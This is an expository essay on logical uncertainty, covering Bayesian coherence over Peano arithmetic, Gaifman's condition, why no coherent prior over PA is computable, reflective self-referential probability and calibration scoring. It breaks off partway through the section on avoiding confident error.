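# Can one system of rational belief cover every statement, avoid confident error, secure agreement and still be computable in practice?

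## The question and its four requirements

Bayesian probability theory is the standard account of how a rational person should hold and revise uncertain beliefs. It assigns each belief a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), sets laws the numbers must obey, and gives a rule for changing them when evidence comes in. This works well for coin tosses, medical tests and the weather, but badly for statements whose truth or falsity already follows from what the reasoner knows, such as an unproved mathematical conjecture or the output of a program whose code is known but which nobody has run. Uncertainty about such statements is called logical uncertainty.

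The open problem is whether one formal system could give a probability to every statement, avoid being confidently wrong, bring honest reasoners who use it to agreement, and run on a computer of limited power. The answer depends heavily on how one interprets these four requirements. As stated, they have a solution too trivial for anyone to want.

### Sentences and their probabilities

"Every statement" has a definite meaning only once we choose a language, usually the language of arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) build this language from symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition, multiplication, exponentiation and "less than", and the logical terms "not", "and", "for every" and "there is". A sentence is a formula in which "for every" or "there is" governs each variable. "For every x there is a y with x < y" is a sentence,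 but "x < 5" is not, because its truth depends on x. This small vocabulary can express the twin prime conjecture and, once we code programs as numbers, the claim that a certain program prints 0 when given a certain input.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. It covers successor, addition and multiplication, and includes the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Some proofs in PA are very short, such as the proof that 1 + 1 = 2. With S for successor, 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. The addition axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y) then give S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0.

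A function P that gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1 is coherent if it obeys two laws, which Mercier and colleagues state in terms of provability:

- if PA proves A, then P(A) = 1;
- if PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

These conditions imply that P(not-B) = 1 − P(B), since PA proves "B or not-B" and proves that the two are not both true. If PA proves that A implies B, then PA also proves that A and not-B are not both true, so P(A or not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B). No probability exceeds 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B). A coherent reasoner is therefore at least as sure of a consequence as of what implies it, and gives the same probability to two sentences that PA proves equivalent.

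Conditionalization is the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states it, a reasoner who becomes certain of E, and learns nothing else, should replace the prior probability of each statement A with the posterior P(A given E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a drawer that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one, tosses it, and gets heads. The prior probability of drawing the two-headed coin was 1/2, and the prior probability of heads was 3/4 (half of 1, plus half of 1/2), so the posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. No evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1 under this rule, which is one reason to assign those values sparingly.

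One well-known argument for obeying the laws of probability, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that breaking them exposes a reasoner to a guaranteed loss of money. A reasoner who gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. A bookmaker can sell the reasoner both tickets for $1.20, pay out one dollar whatever the weather, and keep 20 cents. A set of bets that the reasoner considers individually fair, but that together guarantee a loss, is called a Dutch book. No Dutch book can be made against a reasoner whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws.

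But coherence requires assigning probability 1 to every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet. A coherent reasoner must therefore be logically omniscient, which means it must know every logical consequence of what it believes.

### A bet on a remote digit of pi

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, described a difficulty with the theory. A person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth.

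To illustrate the absurdity with invented figures, suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays $10 if the digit is a 7. Someone who doesn't know the digit will treat the chance as one in ten, value the ticket at $1, and buy it for an expected gain of 50 cents. Computing the digit first would mean buying only when it is a 7, which raises the expected gain to 95 cents (one chance in ten of winning $9.50). The computation is worth at most the extra 45 cents, so no sensible person would run it if it cost $20 of machine time. Yet the digit follows from the definition of pi, so the only coherent values for the ticket are $0 and $10, and the sensible person's $1 counts as irrational. Savage asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether any such amendment would end in paradox.

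Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give a sharper version in *Logical Induction*. Let A be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose A is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies A, since anything implies a provable truth, so by the inequality above a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of A as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper also distinguishes uncertainty about A from ordinary ignorance. Suppose a computer runs a known program on some input. We may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss determined the input, or because the program computes whether some far digit of pi is odd and we haven't done the calculation. Only an observation can resolve the first doubt, but thinking is enough to resolve the second, and the Bayesian rule for learning from observation doesn't help with the second.

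The example is older than Savage's paper. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) observed that, for someone who has not done the calculation, the natural betting probability that the millionth figure of pi is a 7 is 1/10. But his own axioms allowed only 0 or 1. Good thought the problem mattered in practice, and pointed out that chess players and applied mathematicians constantly assume a result because it is very likely. For instance, they take a term of a convergent sequence to be near the limit because the last few terms lie close together.

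His remedy was to weaken one axiom. The original required equivalent propositions to have equal probabilities, and the new version adds the condition "If you have seen that E and F are equivalent". A set of judgments that leads to a contradiction then becomes unreasonable only when someone derives the contradiction, and a theorem gets probability 1 once the reasoner has proved it.

Replying to Savage in 1967, Hacking argued that the problem with pi arises for logical consequences of any sort. He proposed a relaxation similar to Good's, in which a reasoner has to respect an implication only after noticing it. The Dutch book argument has to be weakened too. In its original form, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the customer doesn't. If the digit is not a 7, a bookmaker who has computed it can keep selling the ten-cent ticket and never pay out. It is hard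 to see why losing to better-informed people should show that anyone is irrational.

Good and Hacking remove the absurd demand but put little in its place. A reasoner who has noticed only that the ten possible values of a digit exclude one another could put 99% on a 7 for no reason without violating Good's weakened axiom. The figure of 1/10 comes instead from an expectation that digits nobody can predict will behave as the known ones do. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize the whole family of proposals for leaving open what the probabilities should be before the proof arrives, which is when a reasoner needs them.

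### Rich languages and accessible numbers

A second line of work reached the same territory from the philosophy of science. Rudolf Carnap had tried to define a "degree of confirmation", the probability that a body of evidence lends to a hypothesis, as a matter of pure logic. Putnam, in *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* (1956), took up the common complaint that Carnap's definitions covered only extremely simple languages, far short of what one would need to formalize empirical science. From this and a later paper Mercier and colleagues extract two conditions on any inductive logic. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which means containing at least arithmetic. And its probabilities should be in some sense accessible, because Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. (Good had remarked in 1950 that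 something like Carnap's theory would be necessary if anyone ever built an electronic reasoning machine.)

Accessibility comes in degrees. A probability function is computable if there is a program that takes a sentence and a number n, always halts, and prints a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the sentence's probability. Pi is computable in the same sense, since a program can calculate as many of its digits as we want, given enough time.

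Being limit computable is a much weaker condition. For example, to guess whether a given program ever stops, one can print 0 while it runs and switch to 1 if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but someone who sees a 0 cannot tell whether it is final. Mercier and colleagues judge that, for finite beings, a probability that is only limit computable is as useless as one that arithmetic cannot define at all.

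Tractability is a stricter requirement than computability. A method is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, or 10,000 for n = 100. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, which for n = 100 is about 10³⁰, beyond any machine. Every digit of pi is computable, but no known method of finding the nth digit is tractable. For the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, the index can be written in only 101 digits, yet every known method takes a number of steps at least roughly proportional to the index itself.

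### Strong and weak readings

The requirements of coverage and tractability come from Putnam's conditions. Avoiding confident error has a separate history in statistics, where Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's law" to the advice to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that logic settles. The requirement of agreement comes from economics. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two ideal Bayesians share a prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Each of the four requirements can be read strictly or leniently.

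| Requirement | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every sentence of arithmetic gets a probability | Every sentence in a restricted class does, such as those that a finite calculation can settle |
| No confident falsehood | No false sentence ever gets a probability near 1, and no true one a probability near 0 | This happens rarely, and less and less as the system computes for longer |
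| Agreement | Two honest users end with exactly equal probabilities | They end within ε of each other, except with probability at most δ |
| Tractability | The system answers in polynomial time | Some program computes the answer, however long it takes |

The strong reading of the second row is hard to reconcile with calibration, which means being right about as often as one's stated probabilities imply. A calibrated forecaster who says 99% is wrong about one time in a hundred. If 99% counts as "near 1", the strong reading forbids those errors, so a system that met it would be underconfident whenever it assigned 99%. In practice, the strong reading limits high confidence to what the system has proved. "False" here means false of the ordinary natural numbers. This covers more than "refutable in PA", because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that if PA is consistent, it can neither prove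 nor refute some sentences.

### A system that passes and is worthless

A program takes a sentence A and a fixed limit of N steps, say a million. It writes out strings of symbols in order of length and checks whether each is a valid proof of A or of not-A in Peano arithmetic (PA). It answers 1 if it finds a proof of A, 0 if it finds a proof of not-A, and 1/2 if it reaches N steps without finding either. If two people run versions of the program that search in different orders, they send each other any proofs they find, and each checks the proofs they receive.

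This program satisfies every weak and every strong reading in the table. It gives every sentence a number. Provided PA proves nothing false, which few mathematicians doubt, it never puts a false sentence near 1 or a true one near 0. After the exchange, both people have the same proofs and so give the same answers. If they trust each other, they don't need to send the proofs, since an answer of 1 already shows that a proof exists. The running time has a fixed upper limit. An even simpler program that printed 1/2 for every sentence would also pass, but the proof search reaches certainty about some sentences, and about more of them as N grows.

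Its answers are not coherent, however. There are ten sentences that each give a different possible value for a remote digit of pi. The search settles none of them, so the system gives each a probability of 1/2. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 5. A bookmaker who knows nothing about the digit can sell the system a ticket on each value for 50 cents, with $1 paid on the correct one. The bookmaker takes $5, pays out $1 and keeps $4. Savage's gambler, by contrast, could lose only to someone with better information.

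More computing time fixes the case of the digit, since a long enough search finds the proof, but it does not fix the incoherence. Let A be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. Adding A to the axioms gives a theory that is consistent but still incomplete, so there is a sentence B that the new theory neither proves nor refutes. PA proves that exactly one of the sentences "not A", "A and B", and "A and not B" is true, but it does not prove or refute any of the three. The program therefore gives each of them 1/2, however large N is, and the total is 3/2 when coherence requires 1.

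The other defect is that 1/2 carries no information. We can measure this by the mean squared difference between the probability and the truth, counting a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0. For the ten sentences about the digit, answering 1/2 throughout scores 0.25, while answering 1/10 throughout scores 0.09 and takes no more computing. Checking calibration does not always reveal this difference. If a list contains every unsettled sentence and its negation, exactly half the entries are true, so a program that answers 1/2 to all of them is perfectly calibrated.

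The question therefore has two further, unstated requirements, coherence and informative estimates before proof, and these make the problem hard. Both can be met to different degrees. A system might be coherent at every moment, approximately coherent, or coherent only in the limit of endless computation. Its estimates might count as informative if they match the rate at which similar claims turn out true, as Garrabrant and colleagues ask. They concede that this condition is difficult to state formally. The difficulty is mainly in defining "similar".

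One also cannot simply add coherence to the proof search. A programmer who knows about digits can divide the probability among a digit's ten possible values by hand. To do the same for arbitrary sentences, the program would have to recognize which of them exclude one another. That depends on what PA proves, which no program can determine in every case. Mercier and colleagues looked for a coherent probability function over arithmetic that a program could compute, but the best they could get was a limit-computable one. Garrabrant and colleagues made their logical inductors computable by requiring coherence only in the limit, not at finite times.

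## Giving every sentence a probability

Any definition of coherent probability for arithmetic has to specify which sentences must get probability 1. These can be all the sentences that are true of the natural numbers, or only those that PA proves, which by Gödel's theorem leave out some true ones. The choice affects how well a reasoner using the probabilities can learn from examples and how closely a program can approximate the probabilities.

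### Fixing the numbers

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir chose truth in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982). They wanted a logic that could use arithmetic to help express scientific hypotheses, so they added some empirical symbols to the language of arithmetic. For example, R(n) might mean "it rains on day n". A model of a language specifies which objects "every" and "some" range over and what each symbol means. All of Gaifman and Snir's models have the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as their objects and give addition and multiplication their usual meanings. The models differ only over the empirical symbols, such as which days are rainy.

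Mercier and colleagues state the framework as three conditions on a probability function P:

- if A holds in every such model, then P(A) = 1;
- if A and B hold together in no such model, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B);
- P(some x has F) is the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)).

The condition about limits is called Gaifman's condition. Applied to negations, it makes P(every x has F) the limit of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)) as n grows. If each day independently has a 1/2 chance of rain, "it rains every day" has probability 0, the limit of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

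Mercier and colleagues argue that Gaifman's condition is redundant here, because it follows from the other two once every model has the same objects. Their derivation treats P as a countably additive measure on sets of models, meaning that the measure of an infinite union of sets is the limit of the measures of the finite unions, but the conditions on truth and addition don't guarantee this. Suppose the kth prior in a sequence gives probability 1 to rain on day k and on no other day. Some subsequence converges on every sentence, and the limiting prior satisfies both conditions. Yet it gives "it rains on some day" probability 1 and rain on any particular day probability 0, which violates Gaifman's condition. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, make the same point about a similar class of models, where countable additivity depends on Gaifman's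 condition.

The gap doesn't affect the paper's impossibility results, because the condition on truth is already too strong for purely arithmetical sentences. The same arithmetical sentences are true in all the models, so a sentence that is true of the numbers gets probability 1 and a false one gets 0. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has been open since 1742, but a prior of this kind gives it the correct probability, 1 or 0, from the start.

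Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Suppose a formula True(x) held of the code number of each true sentence and of nothing else. A standard construction called the diagonal lemma produces, for any formula F(x), a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to F applied to G's own code number. Applied to "not True(x)", the lemma produces a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible. If some formula defined a Gaifman–Snir probability function, "x has probability 1" would define truth, so no formula defines one. Since arithmetic can define every computable function and every limit-computable one, no program can compute these probabilities or even converge to them.

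Mercier and colleagues show that letting the models vary doesn't help while Gaifman's condition stays in place. Suppose P satisfies Gaifman's condition but is only required to be coherent over PA, which guarantees probability 1 only for theorems. PA can settle any sentence in which every quantifier has a bound, such as "some number between 90 and 100 is prime", by checking the cases, so P gives each such sentence its truth value, 1 or 0. Each instance of Goldbach's conjecture is a sentence of this sort. If every instance is true, "the conjecture holds up to n" has probability 1 for every n, so by Gaifman's condition the conjecture also has probability 1. If an instance is false, that probability is 0 from that instance on, so the conjecture has probability 0. The twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2, has one more unbounded quantifier.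 By the same reasoning, P gives "there is such a pair beyond n" its truth value for each n, and Gaifman's condition then gives the whole conjecture its truth value. Every sentence of arithmetic has finitely many quantifiers, so repeating this argument shows that P matches the truth on all of them.

Gaifman and Snir knew that formulas could not define their probabilities, so they proposed a weaker requirement. A prior in their framework is determined by the values it gives to elementary empirical sentences, which are combinations such as "it rains on day 3 and not on day 5". They therefore counted a prior as definable if a formula defines it on those sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain nothing of arithmetic except the names of numbers, so the proposal gives up the rich language that the framework was meant to handle. It doesn't help with logical uncertainty,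 because no conjecture is an elementary empirical sentence. If P were instead restricted to arithmetical sentences of limited complexity, Mercier and colleagues note that computable priors would cover only sentences whose quantifiers all have bounds, which a finite calculation settles anyway.

### Learning from examples

Gaifman's condition is hard to give up, because examples cannot fully confirm a general law without it. The probability of "every x has F", given that 0 to n all have F, is P(every x has F) divided by P(F(0) and … and F(n)). Suppose the law has prior probability 0.1. If the denominator falls toward 0.1 as n grows, the ratio approaches 1. If the denominator levels off at 0.2, the ratio never rises above 1/2, however many favorable cases there are. Hutter and colleagues prove that examples can bring a law's probability up to 1 in the limit if and only if the law starts with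 a probability above 0 and satisfies Gaifman's condition.

They also construct a prior that can learn every law in a very wide class. Their language is higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as objects. They use only "separating" models, in which any two different functions that the language can name differ on some argument that it can name. They list all the sentences that hold in at least one separating model, pick such a model for each, and give the ith choice the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true, so the ith sentence on the list gets at least 1/(i(i + 1)).

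Hutter and colleagues prove that such a prior exists but don't give a way to calculate it. Over the natural numbers, their version of Gaifman's condition reduces to Gaifman's own. The argument about Goldbach's conjecture therefore applies once we conditionalize their prior on Peano's axioms, and every arithmetical sentence gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The prior can still be uncertain about ravens or coins.

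A prior that follows Cromwell's law gives a positive probability to every sentence that the axioms don't refute. Hutter and colleagues show that this requirement conflicts with Gaifman's condition. An example in Peano arithmetic (PA) is the sentence "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", which means that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this sentence, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so the prior gives the sentence a positive probability. But PA proves, for each particular n, that n does not code such a proof. Every finite disjunction of cases therefore has probability 0, and Gaifman's condition requires the sentence itself to have probability 0.

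Since PA doesn't refute the sentence, it is true in some model of PA. The "number" that codes the contradiction in that model is an extra element that comes after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Models with such elements are called nonstandard, and a prior without Gaifman's condition can give them weight.

Such a prior learns nothing from checking cases that PA can already prove. Suppose it gives probability 0.3 to "PA is inconsistent". Checking a million numbers and finding no proof of a contradiction leaves the probability at 0.3, because PA proves each of those negative results and a coherent prior already gave them probability 1. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but unprovable in PA, verifying cases would likewise never change its initial probability.

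### Completing arithmetic one sentence at a time

Giving up Gaifman's condition lets a program compute P, though only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues keep the laws of coherence, stated in terms of provability, and build a prior from an observation that Solomon Feferman made in 1960. They list all the sentences of the language as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and start with the axioms of PA. They then go through the list in order, adding each sentence if the theory built so far does not refute it and adding its negation otherwise. Neither step can introduce a contradiction, so the result is a completion of PA, a consistent theory that contains either A or not-A for every sentence A. The prior gives every sentence in the completion probability 1 and every other sentence probability 0. It is coherent because the completion contains every theorem of PA, never contains two sentences that exclude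 each other, and contains "A or B" exactly when it contains at least one of A and B.

No program can carry out these instructions directly, because a search for a refutation may never end. A program can instead make guesses and revise them. The first n sentences have 2ⁿ patterns of acceptance and rejection. The program lists them in dictionary order, with acceptance before rejection, and always guesses the earliest pattern it has not yet refuted. It never returns to a refuted pattern, so its guess changes at most 2ⁿ − 1 times and is eventually right. For the first 20 sentences, that allows about a million changes, and there is no general way to tell which one is the last.

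Conditionalization cannot change a prior whose only values are 0 and 1, so Mercier and colleagues mix several completions. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence A, it can be completed once starting from A and once starting from not-A. The average of the two resulting functions is still coherent and gives A probability 1/2. Someone who then learns A keeps the first completion and discards the second. The same method works with any finite number of completions, each starting from different empirical statements and weighted by fractions that add up to 1. The posterior probabilities are limit computable too, because each is a ratio of two limit-computable numbers.

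A finite mixture still gives probability 0 to many sentences that PA does not refute. An infinite mixture with the weights from Hutter and colleagues' construction fixes this. The i-th completion of PA is made with Aᵢ moved to the front of the list, and it has weight 1/(i(i + 1)). Every sentence that PA does not refute then has positive probability. A program can still approach the values, since only finitely many completions matter for any given margin of error. A limit-computable prior can therefore cover every sentence, be coherent and satisfy Cromwell's law. But the probabilities of undecidable sentences mean little, because they depend on the arbitrary order in which the sentences are listed.

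### Why no program can compute a coherent prior

A prior that is coherent over PA can be limit-computable but not computable. If a program could compute a coherent P, we could use it to build a computable completion of PA, which cannot exist.

Take the sentences in order again, and let C be the conjunction of the choices made so far. At the start C is some theorem, with P(C) = 1. For the next sentence A, coherence gives

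P(C and A) + P(C and not-A) = P(C),

so at least one side keeps half of P(C) or more. We would like to choose the larger side, but no program can do this reliably. If the two are exactly equal, better and better approximations never show it. So we settle for a side that keeps more than a third. Calculate both probabilities with an error of less than a twelfth of P(C), and choose the side whose approximation is larger (either one, if they tie). The larger of the true values is at least P(C)/2, and the two errors together cost less than P(C)/6, so the chosen side keeps more than P(C)/3. At the first step, an error of at most 0.08 is small enough, because it guarantees the chosen side a probability of at least 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34.

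After n steps the conjunction of all the choices has a probability above 1/3ⁿ. This bound determines in advance how precise the next calculation must be, so every step finishes. Since the probability is never 0, and a coherent P gives refuted sentences probability 0, PA never refutes the conjunction. Any contradiction would involve only finitely many of the chosen sentences, so the whole infinite set is consistent with PA. For every sentence, the set contains either that sentence or its negation. It contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the rule would never choose it. A program can find out whether the nth sentence is in the set by running the procedure for n steps.

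But the work of Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser implies that no completion of PA is computable. Suppose a program could decide which sentences belong to some completion T. PA can verify the steps of any finished computation, so there is a formula B(x) such that PA proves B(n) if n is the code number of a sentence in T, and proves not-B(n) if n is the code number of a sentence outside T. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence R that PA proves equivalent to "R's code number does not satisfy B". If R is in T, PA proves that R's code number satisfies B, and so proves not-R, which makes T inconsistent. If R is not in T, PA proves that R's code number does not satisfy B, and so proves R, which puts R in T. Both cases are contradictory, so the program that computed P cannot exist.

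Mercier and colleagues reach the same theorem using a tree with one branch for accepting each sentence and one for rejecting it. They follow the leftmost path that has positive probability at every step. Any path that keeps positive probability is a completion of PA, for the reasons just given, but a program cannot always find the leftmost one. A precise enough calculation will confirm that a branch has positive probability, but no calculation will confirm that its probability is exactly 0, so the program may wait forever at a branch with probability 0. The argument works if the program examines both branches in parallel and takes whichever it first confirms to be positive, though the rule of one third avoids the wait altogether.

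The paper states its theorem for computable priors and for priors that a program can approach only from below or only from above. Including the last two kinds adds little, because P(A) = 1 − P(not-A). A program that gives lower bounds for every sentence therefore also gives upper bounds, and the two together are enough to compute P.

Mercier and colleagues find the result unsurprising in hindsight, since no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA. That fact alone doesn't prove the result, because a coherent prior may also give probability 1 to sentences that are not theorems. For example, no program can decide which sentences follow from the axioms of group theory, but a prior that gives probability 1 to every sentence true in the one-element group and 0 to every other sentence is both computable and coherent over those axioms. Arithmetic is different because no completion of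 PA is computable. The same limit applies to any consistent theory of physics or statistics that includes PA, since a computable coherent prior for that theory would contain one for PA.

A computable system must therefore relax coherence. Mercier and colleagues mention two ways to do this but develop neither. One is to spread probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict one another. The other, much like Hacking's relaxation, is to require only that B has probability 1 given both A and "A implies B".

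### Sentences about their own probability

Sentences of arithmetic can also describe probabilities. A formula defines the limit-computable prior P, so the diagonal lemma produces a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "P(G) is below 1/2". Either G is true and has probability below 1/2, or G is false and has probability at least 1/2. The prior does not assign probability 1 to either case. A paradox could arise only if we required a prior to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own values.

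Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took up this requirement in a 2013 draft that came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language can contain its own subjective probability function even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate. The four researchers add a symbol to the language, here written Pr, and look for a coherent function P that assigns probabilities with Pr interpreted as P itself.

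No coherent P can meet the natural requirement of exact self-knowledge, which is that whenever P(A) lies in some range, P gives probability 1 to the statement that Pr(A) lies in that range. To see why, let G now be equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1/2". If P(G) is below 1/2, then P gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1/2", which is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) is 1/2 or more, then P gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) ≥ 1/2", which is equivalent to not-G, so P(G) = 0. The *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, a commentary on the draft, derives the same contradiction from a sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1".

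The draft's solution is to ask for self-knowledge only up to an arbitrarily small error. Its reflection principle uses open intervals, which exclude their endpoints: for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < Pr(A) < b) = 1.

P(G) still cannot be below 1/2, because P would then give probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1/2" and hence to G. Nor can P(G) be above 1/2, because P would then give probability 1 to "Pr(G) > 1/2" and so probability 0 to G. But P(G) = 1/2 is now consistent. P gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower interval around 1/2. Within these intervals, it gives probability 1/2 to Pr(G) being very slightly below 1/2, and probability 1/2 to Pr(G) being equal to 1/2 or very slightly above.

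That settles one sentence, but P has to satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, including sentences about other sentences' probabilities. The proof that some P does so uses a fixed-point theorem, which G can illustrate. Let p be a guess at P(G), and suppose we are sure that Pr(G) is as close to p as we like. If p is below 1/2, G must have probability 1. If p is above 1/2, G must have probability 0. If p is exactly 1/2, G can have any probability from 0 to 1. Plotted against p, these probabilities form a line that runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2, and continues along the bottom. The line crosses the diagonal, where the probability equals the guess, at 1/2. Under exact self-knowledge, the vertical stretch would be missing and the graph would never meet the diagonal.

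In the general proof the guess is a whole coherent function, and the answers to it are the coherent functions that give probability 1 to every open-interval statement about the guess. At least one answer always exists, since we can take any model of the original theory and let Pr stand for the guessed function. The average of two answers is another answer. And every sequence of coherent functions has a subsequence that converges on every sentence. Under these conditions a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, in its version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees a function that is among its own answers. The theorem does not say how to find this function, and by the argument about thirds no program can compute it if the theory includes PA. (Logical inductors approach the same value of 1/2 on similar sentences.)

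### What reflection costs

Let H be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(H) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, the reflection principle would require P to assign probability 1 to "Pr(H) < 1", and therefore to H, which is a contradiction. So a reflective P assigns probability 1 to H, and also to the equivalent statement "Pr(H) < 1", which is false.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a follow-up to *Definability of Truth*, shows that P gives all its probability to nonstandard models. Since P(H) = 1, reflection also gives probability 1 to "Pr(H) > 1 − 1/n" for each of n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are countably many of these statements, so by countable additivity P gives probability 1 to all of them together with "Pr(H) < 1". No ordinary number is below 1 and above 1 − 1/n for every n, but in a nonstandard model Pr(H) can fall short of 1 by an infinitely small amount.

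This also directly violates Gaifman's condition, because "For some n, Pr(H) is at most 1 − 1/n" has probability 1 while each of its cases has probability 0. Ordinary mathematics need not be affected, since a nonstandard model can agree with the standard one on every sentence that does not mention Pr. The follow-up also shows that one can keep the probability on standard theories, with a version of the reflection principle, if one requires only finite additivity.

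The principle as stated describes P from the outside. A reasoner that uses P to think about its own reliability would also want P to give the principle high probability. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, P can give probability 1 to its own coherence while satisfying the outer reflection principle, but it cannot give any positive probability to its coherence combined with an inner version of the principle. The sentence H shows why. Suppose, inside the language, that Pr is coherent and obeys the open-interval principle. Then Pr(H) < 1 would imply Pr(H) = 1, by the reasoning just given, so Pr(H) must be 1 and H must be false. Coherence and inner reflection together therefore imply not-H. Since P gives not-H probability 0, it must give their combination probability 0 too.

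Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, give axioms for probability instead of constructing a particular P. They extend the usual laws of finitely additive probability to sentences that contain Pr, and add a rule that allows one to infer Pr(A) = 1 from a proof of A. This system is consistent, and all its theorems can be interpreted as true of the ordinary numbers. Adding a limit axiom of Gaifman's kind does not produce an outright contradiction, but it makes the system ω-inconsistent. This means that, for some property F, the system proves that some number has F while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number does not have F. They consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend the finitely additive system as the basis for further work.

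Even the finitely additive system can consistently include very few principles about its own probabilities. Cieśliński and colleagues show that it becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that when A has probability 1, it is certain that A has probability 1. The converse, that A has probability 1 if it is certain that A has probability 1, is safe to add. A principle that Bas van Fraassen regarded as uncontroversial also fails, namely that the probability of A, given that Pr(A) = a, is a. Take H again, and suppose that "Pr(H) = 1" has positive probability. Then by van Fraassen's principle H has probability 1 given Pr(H) = 1. But H is false whenever Pr(H) = 1, so this conditional probability should be 0. Hence "Pr(H) = 1" has probability 0. Since that sentence is equivalent to not-H, Pr(H) = 1. We have now proved this as a theorem, so the rule about proofs gives "Pr(H) = 1" probability 1, which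 contradicts the earlier value of 0.

The reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors avoids this argument because it never makes P certain of an exact value that would let a self-referential sentence produce a contradiction. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead leaves some sentences without an exact value. It adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. For some sentences, the adapted theory establishes only that the probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive. The resulting gaps in coverage occur where a reasoner would be asking about its own beliefs.

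## Keeping the system from being confidently wrong

A coherent reasoner can still be certain of a falsehood. The previous section built a completion of PA from a list of sentences. If PA is consistent but "PA is inconsistent" comes first on that list, the resulting prior gives this false sentence probability 1. We therefore need a separate standard for avoiding confident error, such as a system's calibration, its score under a scoring rule, or its losses to people who bet against it.

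### A number near 10¹⁰⁰

Suppose a reasoner has to estimate the probability that a particular number near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N numbers near N is prime. Since ln(10¹⁰⁰) is about 230, the base rate is 1/230, or 0.43%. Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 improves on this. Only 8 numbers in 35 have none of these factors, and they include every prime of this size, so the rate among them is 0.43% × 35/8, or 1.9%. (A computer can settle the question in well under a second, so the example stands in for harder ones where the reasoner can afford only crude checks.)

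A given number is either prime or composite, so the best probability to assign to its being prime is 1 or 0. MacFie (2017) concludes in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that we can assess uncertainty about mathematics only over a set of questions. Among a million numbers chosen at random near 10¹⁰⁰, for example, about 4,340 are prime. A reasoner who gives each number a 0.43% chance of being prime is calibrated on this set. A reasoner who gives 0 to the 771,000 numbers that have a small factor and 1.9% to the other 229,000 is also calibrated but knows more, so calibration alone does not distinguish the two.

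Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a standard decomposition that does. For each probability x that the reasoner states, let w(x) be the share of questions that get this answer, and f(x) the fraction of those questions where the claim is true. Then

- the calibration score K is the sum of w(x)(f(x) − x)² over all x;
- the refinement score R is the sum of w(x)f(x)(1 − f(x)) over all x.

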